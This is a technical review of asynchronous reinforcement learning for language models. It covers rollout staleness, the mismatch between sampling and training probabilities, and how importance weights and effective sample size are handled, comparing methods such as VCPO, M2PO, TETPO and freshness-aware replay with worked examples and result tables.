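Synchronous training alternates between generating responses and updating the model, so most machines sit idle until the slowest response is done. Asynchronous training removes this wait by having one group of machines generate responses continuously while another updates the model on whatever has arrived. The generating machines load new parameters from time to time. If they do so in the middle of a response, different parts of that response will come from different versions of the model.

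Long delays are hard to avoid when a model uses tools. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, estimate that an agent can take more than 100 minutes to fix a real software bug, plus 5 to 20 minutes for tests, while an update can take as little as one minute. Such a rollout may be 120 updates old by the time training can use it. Even their synchronous runs involve some staleness, because they split each batch of answers to 256 problems over four updates. The last of these uses responses that are three updates old.

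### Mismatch without staleness

Developers optimize inference software for speed, so its probabilities differ slightly from the training software's. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with the ESS ratio, which is the effective sample size divided by the number of responses. With no staleness, the ratio was 1.0 for short answers to mathematics problems but only 0.55 for tool-using responses of up to 12,288 tokens. If the log importance weights are normally distributed, a ratio of 0.55 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.77 nats. For a 12,288-token response with independent errors, that is only about 0.7 percent per token.

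Restricted sampling creates another mismatch. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. Top-p sampling with a limit of 95 percent drops the third token and rescales the others to 0.63 and 0.37. If the training software still uses 0.6 and 0.35, the ratio of training probability to sampling probability is 0.95 for every sampled token, although the model hasn't changed. After 100 such tokens, the weight of the response is 0.006. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes fixing this by recording which tokens the sampler excluded and excluding the same ones during training. When training mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek also reuses the sampler's choice of subnetworks, and calls this crucial for stability.

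### A collapse at ten updates of staleness

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from the MATH dataset, using rollouts up to ten updates old and 512 responses per update. The training objective multiplied each response's advantage by its whole-response importance weight, capped at 8. This rule delayed collapse longer than any other truncation or masking rule they had tried.

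The effective sample size (ESS) ratio, computed from the uncapped weights, declined and then fell sharply. After that, the KL divergence between the generating policy and the current one spiked, and accuracy dropped abruptly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern on GSM8K with rollouts up to 12 updates old.

The cap did not prevent this because it lowers the largest weights but does not raise weights near zero. If five of 512 responses have a capped weight of 8 and the other 507 have a weight of 0.01, the ESS is about 6. The gradient is also smaller, but the optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients by their recent size, so the step may not shrink in proportion, and a handful of responses can determine the direction of a large step.

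A fall in effective sample size (ESS) before a collapse doesn't prove that low ESS causes the collapse. Any rapid change in the policy spreads out the importance weights, so the falling ESS could be an early symptom of some other problem. Testing whether reducing the noise in the advantage estimates prevents the collapse would give better evidence.

### Smaller steps and a minimum-variance baseline

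The method that Huang and colleagues propose, VCPO (variance controlled policy optimization), keeps the cap and adds two remedies. The first scales the learning rate:

learning rate = base rate × √(ESS ratio / ESS ratio without staleness).

This adjustment follows a rule of thumb for optimizers like AdamW, that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, but uses the effective sample size (ESS) as the batch size. If 512 responses have an ESS of 32, and the ratio of ESS to batch size is 1 without staleness, the learning rate falls to a quarter of its base value.

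The second remedy changes the baseline, the number subtracted from each reward to get an advantage. A response with weight w, reward R and log-probability gradient g contributes w·(R − b)·g to the update, where b is the baseline. With exact weights, b doesn't affect the average update, so the variance is smallest when b minimizes the average of w²·(R − b)²·‖g‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

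b = Σ w²·‖g‖²·R / Σ w²·‖g‖².

Suppose the behavior policy produces four responses, W, X, Y and Z, equally often, with importance weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 3. X and Z are correct and earn 1, while W and Y earn 0. If all the gradients have the same size, the group mean is 0.5 and the minimum-variance baseline is 0.96. Replacing the group mean with this baseline reduces Z's contribution from 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, and the mean squared contribution from 0.59 to 0.09. A response that dominates the batch largely sets the baseline, so its own advantage is small. This protects the policy from one lucky or unlucky sample, but it also limits how much the policy can learn about Z from that batch. Because VCPO caps the weights, the baseline also shifts the average update somewhat.

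Each remedy improved stability by itself, and the two together worked best. The table compares VCPO with synchronous training.

| Task | Maximum staleness | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

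The run with tools took about 42 hours instead of 105, a 2.5-fold speedup, because it needed 220 updates instead of 300 and each update was about 1.8 times as fast. On MATH, training stayed stable and matched synchronous accuracy with a maximum staleness of 128 updates, although generation was already no longer the bottleneck at a maximum of 10.

Simpler remedies worked less well in Huang and colleagues' tests. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented the collapse on MATH, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. A small KL penalty for diverging from the starting model didn't prevent collapse on GSM8K and lowered the best accuracy.

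### Truncation, masking and tempering on four weights

Other methods change the weights. The table applies three such changes to the four responses above. Each response's share of the estimate is its weight divided by the sum of the weights, and these shares describe the policy whose average reward the method actually estimates.

| Rule | Weights (W, X, Y, Z) | Shares | ESS | Estimated average reward |
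|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 3 | 2.5%, 7.5%, 15%, 75% | 1.7 | 0.825 |
| Truncation: cap at 2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 2 | 3%, 10%, 20%, 67% | 2.0 | 0.767 |
| Masking: drop above 2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0 | 10%, 30%, 60%, 0% | 2.2 | 0.300 |
| Tempering: power 0.33 | 0.47, 0.67, 0.85, 1.43 | 14%, 20%, 25%, 42% | 3.4 | 0.616 |
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% each | 4 | 0.500 |

Every rule raises the ESS but moves the estimate away from the current policy's true average of 0.825. Truncation adds the least bias here, and masking adds the most because it removes the response that the current policy writes three-quarters of the time. Tempering makes all the weights more equal, so the estimate falls between the averages of the current and behavior policies.

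### M2PO: training on rollouts 256 updates old

Zheng, Zhao and Chen trained models on much older rollouts, all at least 256 updates old once training was under way. Ordinary GRPO with clipping stayed stable but learned less. Without clipping, the model at first did much better, sometimes as well as with fresh data, but then collapsed. The old responses therefore still contained useful information, some of which clipping discarded. The clipped tokens tended to be ones where the model was uncertain, such as words that begin a new step of reasoning.

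Their method, M2PO, replaces the fixed band with a limit on the whole batch. It considers only tokens that an update would push further from the behavior policy, and computes the mean of (log r)², where r is a token's ratio. While the mean exceeds 0.04, it drops the token with the largest value and recomputes the mean. For example, if four such tokens have ratios of 1.05, 1.1, 1.3 and 2, the mean is 0.14, and dropping the last token lowers it to 0.03. M2PO keeps the token at 1.3, which a band of 0.8 to 1.2 would have clipped.

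The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, nearly fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

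Where M2PO trained on stale data beats GRPO trained on nearly fresh data, the gain could come from their different rules for limiting updates rather than from the age of the data. Zheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its average score on these same benchmarks. This raises the reported scores of every method and would hide a decline late in training.

### Dropping only wrong answers

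*DeepSeek-V3.2* masks a whole response if its advantage is negative and the average of log(old probability / current probability) over its tokens is above a threshold. The old probabilities come from the inference software, so this average reflects both staleness and the mismatch between inference and training software. If the threshold were 0.05, a 1,000-token response would be masked once its probability had fallen by more than a factor of e⁵⁰. The current policy would practically never write such a response, so lowering its probability further has little value.

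The company's explanation is that a model learns most from its own mistakes and can be misled by ones it would no longer make. It reports that the mask stabilized some otherwise unstable runs, but gives no measurements. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) similarly traces failures of heavily off-policy GRPO to drift in the later parts of responses with negative advantages, and filters only those parts.

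### TETPO and the dispute over M2PO

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on tempering, developed at LinkedIn. For each group of eight responses to a prompt, TETPO raises the whole-response weights to a power α between 0 and 1, using the largest α that keeps the ESS at or above 85 percent of the group size. The ESS never rises as α increases, so a simple search can find it. In the four-response example, the target ESS is 3.4 and α is 0.33.

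When Qwen3 1.7B was trained on rollouts whose staleness varied randomly from 1 to 32 updates, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.4 percent with TETPO, 42.3 with M2PO, 39.0 with GSPO and 34.2 with GRPO. The TETPO and M2PO averages had standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5 points over three seeds, so TETPO's lead over M2PO is probably real, though small.

In these runs, M2PO's accuracy peaked early and then declined. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues attribute the decline to the mix of rollout ages. They say tokens from the oldest rollouts dominate the second-moment measure, so the mask removes a large part of the batch, sometimes every token it can remove.

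Zheng and colleagues' own results show no such decline. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with M2PO at staleness levels of 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256, and accuracy rose to nearly the same level in all five runs. Age alone therefore doesn't explain the decline. But each run used a fixed staleness, so these results can't rule out a problem with mixing ages. Huang and colleagues did mix ages, and M2PO collapsed on GSM8K with rollouts at most 12 updates old. They too suspect the mixture, but they ran this test on older GPUs, which they chose because these can enlarge the mismatch between sampling and training.

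M2PO's rule makes the proposed mechanism doubtful. The mask never drops a token whose (log r)² is below 0.04, which corresponds to a ratio between 0.82 and 1.22, because once only such tokens remain, their mean is also below 0.04 and masking stops. The mask can therefore remove nearly everything only if nearly every eligible token, including those from recent rollouts, has already moved outside that range. By then the policy has changed drastically, and the masking may be a result of a collapse that has already begun.

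Mixing rollouts of different ages could also do harm in the opposite way. If 90 eligible tokens from fresh rollouts have a ratio of 1 and ten from old rollouts have a ratio of 1.88, the mean squared log ratio is just under the limit of 0.04, so M2PO keeps them all. The fresh tokens lower the mean enough for M2PO to keep large ratios that it would not allow in a batch of uniformly old tokens. Neither research group tested this.

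The TETPO runs also differed in using top-p and similar restrictions when sampling but ignoring them when computing ratios. This made the ratios approximate, which could have affected the results. In a separate comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found M2PO to be a strong baseline, 1.4 points behind the paper's own method in its more off-policy setting.

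### Why no fixed number of updates is safe

In a simple model, the number of updates that can be made before rollouts become too stale depends on response length and learning rate. Suppose each update moves a typical token's log probability up or down by 0.002, and each token keeps moving in the same direction. If the changes are independent across tokens, the standard deviation of a response's log weight is 0.002 × (updates) × √(tokens). Keeping the ESS above 50 percent requires a standard deviation below 0.83, which allows about 19 updates for 500-token responses but only about four for 12,000-token responses. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would allow about ten times as many updates in both cases.

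Experiments support the role of the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH, using GRPO without extra corrections. The machines generating rollouts loaded new parameters at fixed intervals. The table shows the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

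| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the product of the learning rate and the interval between parameter loads on the generating machines was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate doubled the time to collapse, whatever the interval. A lower learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and several unstable runs improved at first. The collapse times are less exact than they look because the experiment could detect a collapse only when the generating machines loaded new parameters, so with an interval of 32, every recorded time is a multiple of 32.

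The limit doesn't carry over to other setups. Zheng, Zhao and Chen trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ on data 256 updates old. Multiplying the two gives 2.56 × 10⁻⁴, which is 80 times the smallest value at which Song and colleagues' runs collapsed. Yet Zheng, Zhao and Chen describe clipped GRPO as stable, though less accurate. The two studies differ in their training problems, batches and how rollouts age, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

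How much staleness a run can tolerate also depends on the correction. With the same model, data and learning rate, training with capped weights failed at a maximum staleness of 10, while training with VCPO did not collapse even at 128. *BAPO* (2025) found that as staleness rose under GRPO, the model's outputs lost variety faster and clipping affected more tokens, so staleness may reduce learning long before a run collapses.

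### Replaying old rollouts

Replay deliberately adds staleness by storing rollouts and training on them again. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept up to 50,000 rollouts and made two extra updates on stored data for each round of generation. They sampled rollouts with large positive or negative rewards more often. A second version also lowered the priority of older rollouts by multiplying it by exp(−age/τ), where age is measured in updates and τ is usually 500.

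| Task | No replay | Replay | Replay with age decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine (success rate) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| AIME mathematics (success rate) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (score from −1 to 3) | 0.49 | −0.91 | 2.30 |

These are the best scores during training. Both versions of replay make the same number of extra updates, so the difference between them comes from the age of the data.

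The decay formula uses the upper limit ESS/m ≤ exp(−KL) and assumes that KL grows in proportion to a rollout's age, although KL grew faster than that in Gao and colleagues' runs. The best τ depended on the task. On Sokoban, scores were 2.30, 1.50 and −0.90 for τ of 500, 1,000 and 1,500. On FrozenLake, the success rates were 0.27, 0.34 and 0.33, so the fastest decay did worst. With τ = 500, a rollout loses half its priority in about 350 updates, so fairly old data can help when training mixes them with fresh data.

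### What a restored ESS measures

VCPO and TETPO both keep the ESS high, but in different ways. VCPO takes smaller steps when the ESS falls, which keeps the current policy closer to the one that wrote the data, so its ESS still describes the current policy. TETPO changes the weights. Its tempered weights are exact importance weights for a different policy, whose probabilities are proportional to

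(current probability)^α × (behavior probability)^(1−α).

A high ESS after tempering therefore means the estimate is precise for this blend, not for the current policy. As with the smoothed weights in the Chatbot Arena test, a high ESS also limits how far the estimate can move. With rewards of 0 or 1, the 85 percent ESS target keeps the estimate within 0.21 of the group's unweighted average. In the four-response example, the true value is 0.325 from that average, so the estimate can't reach it.

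Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the blend's average reward and the current policy's. In the example, the bound is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the actual gap is 0.21. They say they haven't characterized the bias from small groups and from choosing α using the same data.

For long responses, tempering may remove most of the variation in the original weights. If log weights are normally distributed with standard deviation s, an ESS of 85 percent requires α to be about 0.4/s. With s = 4, α is 0.1, and the blend is much closer to the behavior policy than to the current one. The comparison had no run with α fixed at 0, so we can't tell from it how much the remaining differences in weight contributed.

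Tempering never sets a weight to zero, but TETPO also applies PPO's clip to the tempered weights, with a band of 0.8 to 1.2. Z is the correct response that the current policy writes most often. After normalization, it has a weight of 1.68 and a positive advantage, so the clip removes its gradient.

Tempering can still be suitable for training, because an update can improve the policy without accurately estimating its average reward. M2PO is an example, with a threshold that allows a typical token log-ratio of 0.2. Over 1,000 independent tokens, a response's log weight then has a standard deviation of 6.3 nats, and the ESS fraction is about e⁻⁴⁰, which is too low to estimate anything about the current policy. Models trained this way still matched those trained on nearly fresh data.

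A high ESS doesn't guarantee good training, even with unaltered importance weights. In Huang and colleagues' MATH experiment, the run with a tenth of the learning rate had an ESS similar to VCPO's but finished with lower accuracy. Its policy stayed close to the data partly because it learned slowly.
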